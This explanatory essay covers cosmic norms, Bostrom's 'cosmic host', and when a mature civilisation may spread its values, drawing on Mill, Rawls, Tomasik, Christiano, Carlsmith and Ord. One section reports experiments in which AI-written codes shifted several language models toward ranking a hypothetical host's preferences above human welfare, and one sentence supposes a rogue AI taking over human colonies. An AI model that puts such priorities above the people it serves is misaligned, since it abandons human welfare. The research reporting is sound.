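Critch expects the most widely accepted norms to be about respecting boundaries, from cell membranes and skin to national borders, and crossing them only with consent. On a cosmic scale, such a norm would require aliens to get our consent "in some fashion" before they visit Earth or fill our surroundings with copies of themselves, ideas or artefacts. It would restrain uninvited missionaries as well as invaders, but only those who had reasoned their way to it. It would also explain something the zoo hypothesis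 doesn't, which is how many civilisations could leave Earth alone without an earlier one having persuaded or forced them.

It is unclear how a visitor would obtain consent without making contact first. Critch also deliberately puts off arguing that boundaries matter, so his conclusion is mostly an appeal to intuition. In the comments on the essay, one reader asked why aliens would need permission from humans, who have so little to offer them. Another expected the most aggressive expanders to dominate because they would hold the most resources. The cryptographer Wei Dai asked why civilisations would settle on norms when they could merge all their goals into one, and suggested that most civilisations might be AI systems that other species had created by accident. Critch replied that merging goals is itself a risky crossing of boundaries. A partner might exaggerate its preferences to get a larger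 share, for example, so each party would first need rules about whether, how and how much to merge.

Critch wants people to feel free to reject these norms, which he thinks probably allow civilisations time to work out what they endorse. He also doubts that AI systems would discover and obey the norms automatically.

The March 2026 essay proposes a minimal list of norms. Civilisations should keep their beliefs accurate, give some weight to everyone who can be helped or harmed, put preventing extreme suffering first, compromise with others whose decisions are linked to theirs, and avoid irreversible steps. The essay acknowledges that many people dispute the priority given to suffering. The list resembles the concerns of people who write about these questions. This might be because careful thinkers everywhere would share those concerns, or because people who already held them wrote the list.

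### A ladder of assumptions

*What can we say about the cosmic host* treats Bostrom's argument as a ladder, in which each rung depends on those below it:

- **Rationality.** Some notion of rationality is a useful guide to how superintelligences and aliens behave.
- **Coordination.** Some advanced civilisations can coordinate on a large scale, possibly without contact.
- **Preferences.** They have stable preferences about the cosmos as a whole.
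- **Normativity.** Some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
- **Discoverability.** A superintelligence could find out what they are.

Even the lowest level of convergence, on intermediate goals, is in doubt. The essay cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who modelled agents with randomly chosen preferences and found only weak tendencies towards common intermediate goals. The highest level may require more than intelligence, because civilisations may need evidence from telescopes or physics to learn whether a host exists.

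According to the essay, norms could form in several ways, and each can fail differently. Civilisations that meet could develop norms much as human societies do, but they might be able to check only what happens along their shared borders, and a much stronger civilisation might coerce the weaker one. A civilisation could also try to influence places beyond its control. Because bargaining would take so long, the parties would have to settle their policies in advance, which works only if they can make promises that others believe across interstellar distances. This approach also assumes that influence takes fewer resources than conquest.

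The third way civilisations could come to share norms is through the correlated reasoning that Oesterheld sets out. It requires neither travel nor promises, but it fails if civilisations' decisions are too weakly correlated or their decision theories are incompatible. The essay describes it as the most speculative of the three.

Even if the host agreed on its norms, some mature civilisations might not belong to it. Some might have shut themselves down for billions of years to wait for a colder universe, where computing would be more efficient. They could wake to find a cosmic order they had no part in making. The smaller the host's share of all mature civilisations, the weaker its claim to speak for them.

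### Testing language models

Although researchers cannot question the host directly, they can question AI systems. The companion essay *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* reports tests of whether language models would side with cosmic norms if instructed to take them seriously.

The instructions came from a simulated debate. Six AI delegates, including a Kantian, a consequentialist and an advocate for the cosmic host, proposed changes to a 37-clause code of conduct modelled on one that the AI company Anthropic had described publicly. Another model merged their proposals into finished codes that put the chance that the host exists at either 10% or 90%. Models from several developers were then given one of these codes or none, and in each of 30 imaginary dilemmas they chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the host's preferences.

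Without a code, Google's Gemini 3 Pro put the host first in 18% of its answers, compared with 3–7% for two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and 0–11% for two of OpenAI's GPT models. The 90% code raised Gemini's figure by 17 percentage points, or about five of the thirty dilemmas, and the 10% code lowered it by 15. Claude Opus 4.6's figure changed by only 3 points. Claude Opus 4.5 focused much less on human welfare, but mostly switched to reducing suffering. GPT-5.1 put the host first slightly less often.

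To check whether Gemini was just responding to talk of aliens and simulations, the experiment included a code that left all of that out and kept only the abstract reasoning about which policies similar agents should adopt. Under this code, Gemini's preference for the host rose by 25 points, more than it had under the 90% code. That suggests the reasoning mattered, but the abstract code also lacked the 90% code's rule that preventing severe suffering comes first. In one dilemma, a machine helped cosmic coordination but caused trillions of simulated minds to suffer, and the rule led several models to stop the suffering when they would otherwise have kept the machine running.

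Most tests ran only three times, and language models wrote both the dilemmas and the codes. The models were also following a prompt, and training them on a code might have changed them more. The project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, lists follow-up experiments that look for this kind of reasoning inside a model.

The results are relevant to convergence, though they can't show what aliens would think. These models had learned from much of the same human writing, yet their answers shifted in different directions when they read the same code. If minds with so much in common disagree, Bostrom's hope that AI advisers will lead unrelated civilisations to the same norms looks optimistic. However, a later version of Gemini gave answers closer to the other models', so some of the differences may not last.

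### Agreement or domination at a distance?

If humanity kept a rule only because stronger beings might punish it for breaking the rule, that would look more like obedience than agreement.

The host dominates us if it could easily impose its rule on us, which depends on what it can reach. A simulator could rewrite our world at any time, so it dominates us even if it never interferes. A civilisation whose ships will arrive in a million years may come to dominate our descendants. A civilisation beyond the cosmic horizon never will, because it can affect only its own territory. In one of the debates that accompanied the model tests, Claude Opus 4.1 similarly objected that deferring to aliens and deferring to simulators need entirely different justifications.

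A civilisation beyond the horizon could still try to threaten us. In the music example, A gets 14 if both sides concede and 10 if neither does. It would also have got 10 if B had never existed, so by Steiner's test the prospect of B's concession is an offer. But suppose B decides to fill its worlds with noise that A hates unless it expects A to leave some planets wild, and A loses 6 units if B does so. A now gets 8 if it complies and 4 if it refuses. Both are worse than the 10 it would have got without B, so B has made a threat, even though it sent no message and can't touch anything A owns. A's best defence may be a settled policy of ignoring such threats, since B gains nothing by threatening someone it expects to refuse. Bostrom may have had something similar in mind when he remarked, without elaborating, that "game theory may be morally suspect".

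Fear could also lead civilisations to follow the same rule. If every civilisation, including the strongest, suspected that a stronger one was watching, all of them might follow the rule even though none could enforce it on the rest. None would be dominating the others, but the rule wouldn't be a norm either, because each would follow it out of fear of the watcher, regardless of what it expected its equals to do. Any civilisation that became convinced there was no watcher would have no reason to continue.

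If we kept a simulator's rule because we thought it morally right, the rule would be less fragile and we would be acting on our own judgement. But the simulator would still dominate us, because it could still overrule us.

The passenger who leaves the window open is the most helpful of Bostrom's examples, because the strong person gives way. The strong person's reason for doing so has nothing to do with fear, and it also applies to the host. If we should respect the host's wishes about what we share with it, the host should respect ours. Bostrom also compares us to house guests and new immigrants, who should follow the local rules even if they find them odd. Those comparisons are weaker, because guests and immigrants chose to come, while we were born here.

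Bostrom's suggestion that cosmic norms might be part of morality itself depends on how the host makes those norms. He thinks a newcomer might have some say, but he lists several ways the host could count votes, including one vote per civilisation, one per joule of energy, and extra votes for the powerful. He says we should not insist on the method we find fairest. If power decided the votes, a morality based on the result would be the will of the strong, unless the idealised version of the norms corrected for this.

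The argument from the host's better judgement is weaker if the host's members agreed out of fear of one another or as a compromise, because their agreement would then be weak evidence of what is right. The host also isn't talking to us, so we can consult it only by imagining how our conduct would look to an outsider. Bostrom recommends doing that and keeping resources in reserve until we know more, which is close to the ordinary case for restraint under moral uncertainty.

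Bostrom points out that some of the prudential reasons for following cosmic norms depend on our ignorance. If a later, better-informed humanity discovered that no one could reward or punish it, it would keep following the norms only if it had come to care about them for moral reasons.

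## When would a mature civilisation be justified in spreading its values?

Suppose a mature civilisation, A, thinks slavery is a terrible wrong and finds a younger civilisation, B, in which a tenth of the people own the rest. A could leave B alone. It could only set an example and argue against slavery. It could enforce a minimal code that forbids only the worst acts, such as slavery and mass murder. Or it could impose a full set of values and decide how B's people raise their children and use their moons.

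A is strong enough to do any of these, so B's future depends on what A thinks it has a right to do.

### Leaving others alone

In *On Liberty* (1859), the British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that a society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never just for his own good. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, published the same year, he wrote that an aggressive war to spread an idea is as criminal as one for territory or revenue.

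Mill thought that outsiders should generally not fight even for people rebelling against their own tyrants. In his view, the only good test of whether people are ready to govern themselves is whether enough of them will face hardship and danger for it. The struggle also teaches them to value the freedom they win. If foreigners win it for them, he thought, some general or group of conspirators will soon take it away. Governments imposed from outside have a poor record, roughly as he would have predicted.

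Mill's test assumes that a people who want freedom badly enough can win it. He saw that this assumption fails when a foreign army props up the tyrant, and he made an exception for that case. Robot soldiers would have the same effect. If B's slave owners have them, nine-tenths of the population could be willing to die for freedom and still lose, so we couldn't judge from their defeat whether they were ready for it.

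The politician Richard Cobden, a contemporary of Mill's, wanted a stricter rule. In *Nonintervention*, he argued that no state may interfere by force in another state's domestic affairs without that state's consent, even to do it good. But B's government consists of slave owners, so it will refuse A's help for the slaves.

John Rawls gave a different argument for restraint in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He imagined a Muslim country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold high office. It doesn't attack its neighbours, it protects basic human rights, it lets people of other religions worship, and its rulers consult every group before they decide. Rawls called such a society decent, though not liberal, and argued that liberal societies should treat it as an equal and not use sanctions, or even subsidies, to make it liberal. He thought a decent people deserves respect and is more likely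 to reform itself if outsiders don't treat it with contempt.

Critics reply that Rawls respects peoples at the expense of individuals. A Christian in Kazanistan who wants to be a judge gains nothing from the respect foreigners show her government. A would face the same objection if B were decent but unequal and A left it alone. The Christian can still argue her case at home, though, and Rawls's requirement that rulers consult every group gives her some chance of being heard. But B keeps slaves, who have no such chance, and Rawls would not have counted it as decent.

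### Mill's exception for "barbarians"

Mill meant his rule for "civilized peoples" such as those of Christian Europe. He wrote that barbarians had no rights as a nation, except a right to treatment that would make them fit to become one as soon as possible. His main reason, in an extract from the essay published separately as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, was that international rules depend on each side keeping them and barbarians couldn't be relied on to do so. He added that foreign conquest was likely to benefit them. In *On Liberty* he said that such peoples could only obey "an Akbar or a Charlemagne", if they were lucky enough to find one, though Charlemagne had Saxons baptised by force.

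This exception conflicts with Mill's argument. If people learn to be free by struggling for freedom, a conqueror can't teach them by ruling them, however backward they are. Mill had also worked for 35 years for the East India Company, which governed much of India, so he belonged to the side that decided who was civilised and profited from the decision. Captain Kirk had the same advantage when he decided that a planet run by a computer fell outside the Prime Directive.

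If A adopted Mill's rule, it would probably classify us as barbarians, because the gap between A and us would be far wider than any gap between human societies in 1859. A would then owe restraint only to civilisations about as advanced as itself, which it couldn't easily conquer anyway.

Even so, Mill held that the ordinary moral rules between individuals still applied to barbarians, so A could not kill B's people for their land. His point about reciprocity could be turned into a test, since A can observe whether B keeps its agreements. For the test to be fair, someone other than A would have to judge the result, and A would have to take the test too.

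### Example and argument only

In *On Liberty* Mill also discussed the Mormons of Utah, some of whom then practised polygamy. A writer had proposed a "civilizade", a crusade to civilise them. Mill disliked polygamy, but he answered that its opponents could send missionaries to preach against it. He thought they had no right to do more, as long as the Mormons let dissatisfied members leave and the people who suffered under the custom did not ask outsiders for help.

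B meets neither condition if its slaves are begging for help and have no way off the planet. A could give them a way off by offering to take anyone who wanted to leave. This would require no force if the owners let people board, but they probably wouldn't.

The best argument for restricting A to persuasion is that B can then correct A. If A's case against slavery is sound, B's people can examine it and come to believe it themselves. If some other part of A's morality is mistaken, they may notice, and A may learn from them. But persuasion takes time, and it does not help slaves who die while A is still arguing with their owners.

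Longtermists have disagreed about whether even peaceful persuasion is a good use of resources. Brian Tomasik, who works on reducing suffering, made a case for it in *Values Spreading Is Often More Important than Extinction Risk* (2013), on his site Reducing Suffering. His example is people who want to fill the universe with "utilitronium", another name for hedonium. Suppose *N* people are competing to shape the future, *U* of them want utilitronium, and *P* is the chance that humanity colonises space. If each person's goals get an equal share of the resources, the expected share for utilitronium is:

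*P* × *U*/*N*

Raising *P* by 1% does as much good as raising *U* by 1%, so supporters should work on whichever is easier to raise. Tomasik guessed that an organisation with millions of dollars would be lucky to improve humanity's chances by 0.1%, but that it might increase the number of supporters by between 1% and 10%. Spreading values has this advantage only when few people already hold them. If 50 million of 500 million people already wanted utilitronium, 50,000 converts would increase the number of supporters by only 0.1%.

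Persuasion's advantage over preventing extinction also shrinks if other futures have some value. Suppose only one person in 100,000 wants utilitronium, and a future without it is worth a ten-thousandth as much as a future full of it. Preventing extinction is then eleven times as valuable as the simple formula implies. Tomasik thought persuasion would still be more valuable, because such a small movement could grow very quickly.

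But everyone else with an unusual goal can make the same calculation. In *Against moral advocacy*, Christiano (2013) argued that changing society's long-term values would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible. His reason, quoted in *Considerations for growing the pie*, is that people can use their resources to enlarge the pie or their own share of it, and nearly everyone would prefer a world in which they all enlarged the pie.

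Suppose two groups each hold half of a pie worth 100. Each can either add 10 to the pie, with the gain split equally, or use propaganda to move 8 from the other group's share to its own. If both enlarge the pie, each ends up with 60. If both use propaganda, the campaigns cancel out and each has 50. But if one uses propaganda while the other enlarges the pie, the propagandist gets 63 and the other gets 47. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both may choose propaganda, leaving each with 10 less than if both had enlarged the pie.

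Christiano also said he was strongly inclined to give some weight to what other people would want on reflection, even where it differed from what he would want. A commenter on *Considerations for growing the pie* was more cynical, and thought the biggest winners are people who praise growing the pie while arranging to take it, a strategy that earns 63 in the example.

Critics of value spreading also worry about overconfidence. Someone might reasonably believe that she has thought about her values more carefully than 99.9% of humanity. That would still leave about eight million people who have thought as carefully as she has, and many of them disagree with her.

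Tomasik later added a note to his essay saying that he disagreed with it insofar as it encouraged people to defect in prisoner's dilemmas, and that he now found Christiano's case for compromise more persuasive than he had realised. He still defended some forms of persuasion. He wrote that offering people arguments and thought experiments that help them discover what they care about is not hostile to anyone, whereas pure self-promotion wastes resources.

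Baumann's *Arguments for and against moral advocacy* (2017) similarly distinguishes advocacy that helps people reflect from advocacy that merely promotes a view. He adds that values are rarely exact opposites. For example, nobody wants to make total welfare as low as possible, so a campaign for compassion may take little or nothing from anyone else. If he is right, the contest over the pie is a poor model for A's arguments against slavery, but a good one for two mature civilisations that both flood B with advertisements for their religions.

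### Enforcing a minimal code

In 1994, killers in Rwanda murdered around 800,000 people in about a hundred days. A small United Nations force stayed in the country, but its orders kept it from stopping them, and persuasion would have been too slow. In 2005 the world's governments agreed that when a state fails to protect its people from genocide, others have a responsibility to act through the United Nations. If that is right for states, A seems to have an even stronger duty, because it could probably stop a massacre on B's planet in minutes without losing anyone.

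An essay on Mill from the Carnegie Council describes three principles that people try to follow at once: help others regardless of borders, respect each nation's right to govern itself, and accept that no higher authority keeps the peace. A minimal code is one way to combine them. Rawls's version has a short list of human rights, including life, personal property and freedom from slavery. Under it, outsiders must tolerate a society that respects these rights, and in grave cases may intervene against one that doesn't.

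Rescuers may still have other motives. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 and drove out the Khmer Rouge, who had caused the deaths of between one and a half and two million people. The invasion almost certainly saved many lives, but Vietnam mainly wanted to end attacks across its own border. It then installed a friendly government and kept troops in the country for a decade, during which Cambodians did not fully govern themselves.

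A code against severe suffering might also not stay minimal. The philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for probes that would relieve wild animals' suffering on other planets. If A must stop B's slave owners because slaves suffer, it is hard to see why it should ignore the animals that parasites are eating alive in B's forests. A principle that only wrongdoing justifies force would exclude parasites, but the animals' pain is just as bad without a wrongdoer, and an A that mainly cared about suffering would end up managing the entire biosphere.

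Tomasik shares Pearce's concern but doubts that such missions would help overall. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2011), he points out that nobody has found alien animals, that any alien life may be microbes or plants, and that environmentalists would want to leave it alone. Settlers might also spread Earth's wild animals to planets that had none, or run vast numbers of simulated minds, some of which would suffer. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that used the rest for computing could create far more suffering than it relieved. Tomasik puts the chance that human colonisation of space would increase total suffering at about 70%, leaving aside any happiness it would create.

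He also considers whether humans should settle space to keep crueller aliens from doing so. Suppose colonisation by aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering, and colonisation guided by humane values would cause half a unit. Settling first is then better if there is more than a 50% chance that aliens would otherwise come. But competition or a rogue AI might take over the human colonies, which would then cause as much suffering as alien ones. If there is a 50% chance of that, human colonisation would cause 0.75 units on average, and settling first is better only if the chance of aliens is above 75%.

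Tomasik finds it hard to be so confident that other civilisations would come. Riché's disputed estimate of at least 84% would be just high enough. The calculation also assumes that humans are kinder than the average civilisation, which most civilisations would probably assume about themselves.

Anyone who enforces a minimal code also has to decide when to stop. The nightwatchman's code might last for more than a hundred billion years. In support of temporary rules, Forethought quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is an act of force and not of right. If A lived 500 light years away and its code lapsed unless renewed, people on B's planet would have to decide whether to renew it. The owners would vote to drop the ban on slavery at the first opportunity, so the people it had freed, who outnumber the owners nine to one,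 would also need a vote.

### Imposing a full set of values

Civilisation A might have thought about ethics for a million years and be right about all of it. Civilisation B would then make avoidable mistakes for as long as it kept its own values. B's people might eventually be grateful for A's intervention, as many West Germans and Japanese were for the political changes the Allies imposed after 1945.

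But A can't safely assume that it is right. Suppose five civilisations hold incompatible values, and each is 90% sure that its own are correct. At most one of them is right. If each imposes its values whenever it is at least 90% sure, at least four will impose mistaken ones. The rule then fails at least 80% of the time, although each civilisation expected it to fail 10% of the time. They couldn't all reasonably be that confident given the same evidence, because the probabilities of incompatible views can't add up to more than 100%, and theirs add up to 450%. An outsider with no reason to prefer any of the five should give each at most a 20% chance of being right.

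Such numbers don't by themselves show that imposing values makes matters worse. Suppose only one of the five civilisations is right, and one of them, chosen at random, imposes its values on another. There is a 20% chance that it spreads the correct values, a 20% chance that it replaces them with mistaken ones, and a 60% chance that it replaces one mistake with another. If it instead imposes its values on all the others, there is a 20% chance that all five end up right and an 80% chance that none do. Either way, an average of one civilisation in five ends up right, the same as if they had left each other alone.

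So the argument needs a further reason against conquest, and there are at least two candidates. First, conquest destroys lives and resources, which makes it a bad gamble if it brings no gain on average. Second, it ends disagreements that might have led the five to discover who was mistaken. If they leave one another alone, the correct values survive somewhere and others can still adopt them, but if one conquers the rest, there is an 80% chance that nobody holds those values any more.

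A would probably reply that some civilisations have better evidence than others. This is surely true, and an outsider could in principle come to trust A more than the rest. But to raise A's chance of being right from 20% to 90%, the outsider would need evidence 36 times as likely to exist if A was right as if it was wrong. A's certainty wouldn't count, since all five are equally certain. A's million years of study might count for something, but not if one of the others had studied for as long and reached a different conclusion.

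Independent agreement would be better evidence that A's values are correct. Suppose civilisations that have never heard of A arrive at its values half the time if those values are correct, and a tenth of the time if they aren't. Finding two that had done so would raise the probability that A is right from 20% to about 86%, and finding three would raise it to about 97%. A would lose this evidence if it imposed its values on other civilisations first.

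The argument also gives no reason to reject a rule that all five accept. They might disagree about music, gods and the purpose of life and still agree that slavery is wrong. A could then be much more confident about a minimal code than about its values as a whole.

The claim that at most one of the five is right assumes that there is a moral truth. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), considers both the possibility that there is one and the possibility that there isn't. On one subjectivist view, the correct values for someone are those they would hold after reflecting in the way they prefer. All five civilisations could then be right about their own values despite disagreeing. But A would lose its main excuse for imposing its values, because it could no longer claim to be correcting B's mistakes.

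### When does shaping values become tyranny?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith addresses this question in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He responds to Robin Hanson, who accuses people worried about AI of fearing future machines merely for being different, and points out that our human descendants will probably have strange values too.

Carlsmith agrees that people have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones, but he thinks some differences do justify fear. If a man who likes killing gains power, his neighbours may try to control him, and tolerance has never required them to leave him alone. This supports a minimal code, under which B may be as strange as it likes as long as it doesn't kill or enslave anyone.

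Carlsmith's discussion of future people bears on more ambitious plans, such as populating a lifeless planet. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only to make paperclips. Someone diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. Carlsmith says this doesn't brainwash Sally, because she never existed. By the same reasoning, A does less wrong if it chooses which minds to put on a lifeless planet than if it rewrites the minds of people already living in B. But Carlsmith is still uneasy about controlling people who don't exist yet, and thinks anyone planning to do so should take that unease seriously.

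He also explains why later gratitude proves little. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves. We are, but nearly anyone would be glad of whatever process gave them their values. A population that wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had prevented it from existing. If A rewrote B's minds, B's gratitude would be equally worthless as evidence, because A could have made B grateful whatever values it installed.

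Carlsmith instead asks whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't controlled us. If Aristotle would have agreed that slavery was wrong once someone explained why, then preventing its abolition would have defeated his own deeper purposes. This test gives A a reason not to fix its present values for ever, since it may be as wrong about something as Aristotle was about slavery. It gives B less protection, because if A reflected for another million years and still hated B's way of life, the test would allow A to control B.

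If civilisation A wants to change civilisation B's values, it could ask whether B's people would accept the change after hearing the arguments and thinking them over in their own way. Shaping their values begins to look like tyranny when A stops caring about the answer, or ensures that nobody in B can ever give a different one.

### Trading with people who disagree

Instead of tolerating slavery or invading B, A may be able to trade with B. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes exchanges that are possible only because the parties' moral views differ. Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he becomes a vegetarian, and each thinks the world is better for it. Opponents can trade too. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher the same amount to a campaign for gun control. Because the donations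 would roughly cancel out, they both give the money to Oxfam, which they both like.

Two mature civilisations sending rival missionaries to civilisation B could agree to cancel both missions and use the resources to cure B's plagues instead. A website called Repledge tried something similar with opposing American political donations in 2012, but it closed before cancelling any, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

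For a trade like this to work, Paul has to trust both that Victoria is really paying and that she wouldn't have given the money anyway. Between civilisations, inspectors or an enforcer might solve the first problem, but the second would be harder. If A paid young civilisations not to launch self-replicating probes, some that had never meant to launch any would start planning to, in order to be paid.

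A could also buy the slaves' freedom. Britain did something like this in 1833, when Parliament voted to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's yearly spending. The slaves got no compensation, and most had to go on working for their former owners for several years. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* acknowledges that compromises favour those with power, and B's slaves would have no bargaining power unless A bargained for them. The owners might also threaten to treat the slaves worse to raise the price.

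MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will come to agree on morality, so they hope trade can achieve much of what others expect from agreement. Today people with different values agree on curing diseases and ending poverty, since health and wealth are useful for almost anything. Once they are healthy and rich, they will want different things, just as two people who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Even if there is a moral truth, it may seem so alien that few would act on it, and if there is none, there is no reason to expect different ways of reflecting to lead to the same values.

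In one of the essay's examples, most people want a pleasant, familiar society, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. If they trade so that the majority gets the Milky Way and the minority gets every other galaxy within reach, both get nearly everything they want. Trade works less well when both sides want every galaxy. It can also work badly between groups that seem alike. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because a temple can't be dedicated exclusively to both gods.

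These possibilities made MacAskill more hopeful. He once thought that a surviving humanity would achieve less than 1% of its potential value, and he now says 5–10%. But Forethought warns that if one group can extort another by threatening to create what the other hates most, even a few threats carried out could outweigh the gains from all the trades. Civilisations that wanted to trade would therefore need some way to ban such threats, and somebody to enforce the ban.

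### Can anyone enforce a rule against enforcement?

In 1849 the Hungarians were close to winning their independence from Austria when Russia sent an army to crush them. Mill thought that England and France should have warned Russia that they would fight for Hungary if it interfered. "Intervention to enforce non-intervention is always rightful, always moral, if not always prudent," he wrote. His reason was that if only free countries follow the rule against intervening, tyrants can still help each other put down revolts, and nobody can help the people revolting.

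Suppose A announces that no civilisation may force its values on another. A third civilisation, C, invades B to convert it, and A drives C out. C complains that A has forced a value on it, namely respect for other civilisations' independence.

A can enforce the rule by force without contradicting it if the rule forbids only using force first. Police may use force to stop an assault without becoming criminals, and A can likewise defend B while leaving C free to believe and preach whatever it likes. Even if C never agreed to the rule, A can't respect both C's wish to invade and B's wish not to be invaded.

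It is harder to say what counts as using force first. C may have settled every star around B without touching anything B owned, or secretly funded one of B's political parties. B's slaves could say their owners used force first, and that A should therefore drive out the owners too. Mill thought outsiders should usually leave such a conflict to the people involved. Defenders of the minimal code would disagree, but they would then have to explain why C's invasion is wrong if C came to free the slaves. Their best answer is probably that C may free the slaves but may not then convert them.

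A rule against domination would be more paradoxical than a rule against conquest. While A could enforce a ban on conquest without conquering anyone, it could stop every would-be dominator by itself only if it were far stronger than any of them. It would then dominate them all, even if it never interfered.

The enforcers could avoid this if none of them were strong enough to rule the others. Mill expected that the first country to defend the principle would soon lead an alliance of free peoples. If ten equally strong civilisations agreed to unite against any member that attacked, an aggressor would face nine opponents, and no member could rule the rest alone. They might be slow to act across interstellar distances, and six of them could still join forces against the other four. But A would at least have to keep the rule itself, because the other nine could punish A if it didn't. Mill excluded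 barbarians from his rule because nobody could rely on them to keep it in return. If A were stronger than all the others combined, they would have the same reason to distrust A.
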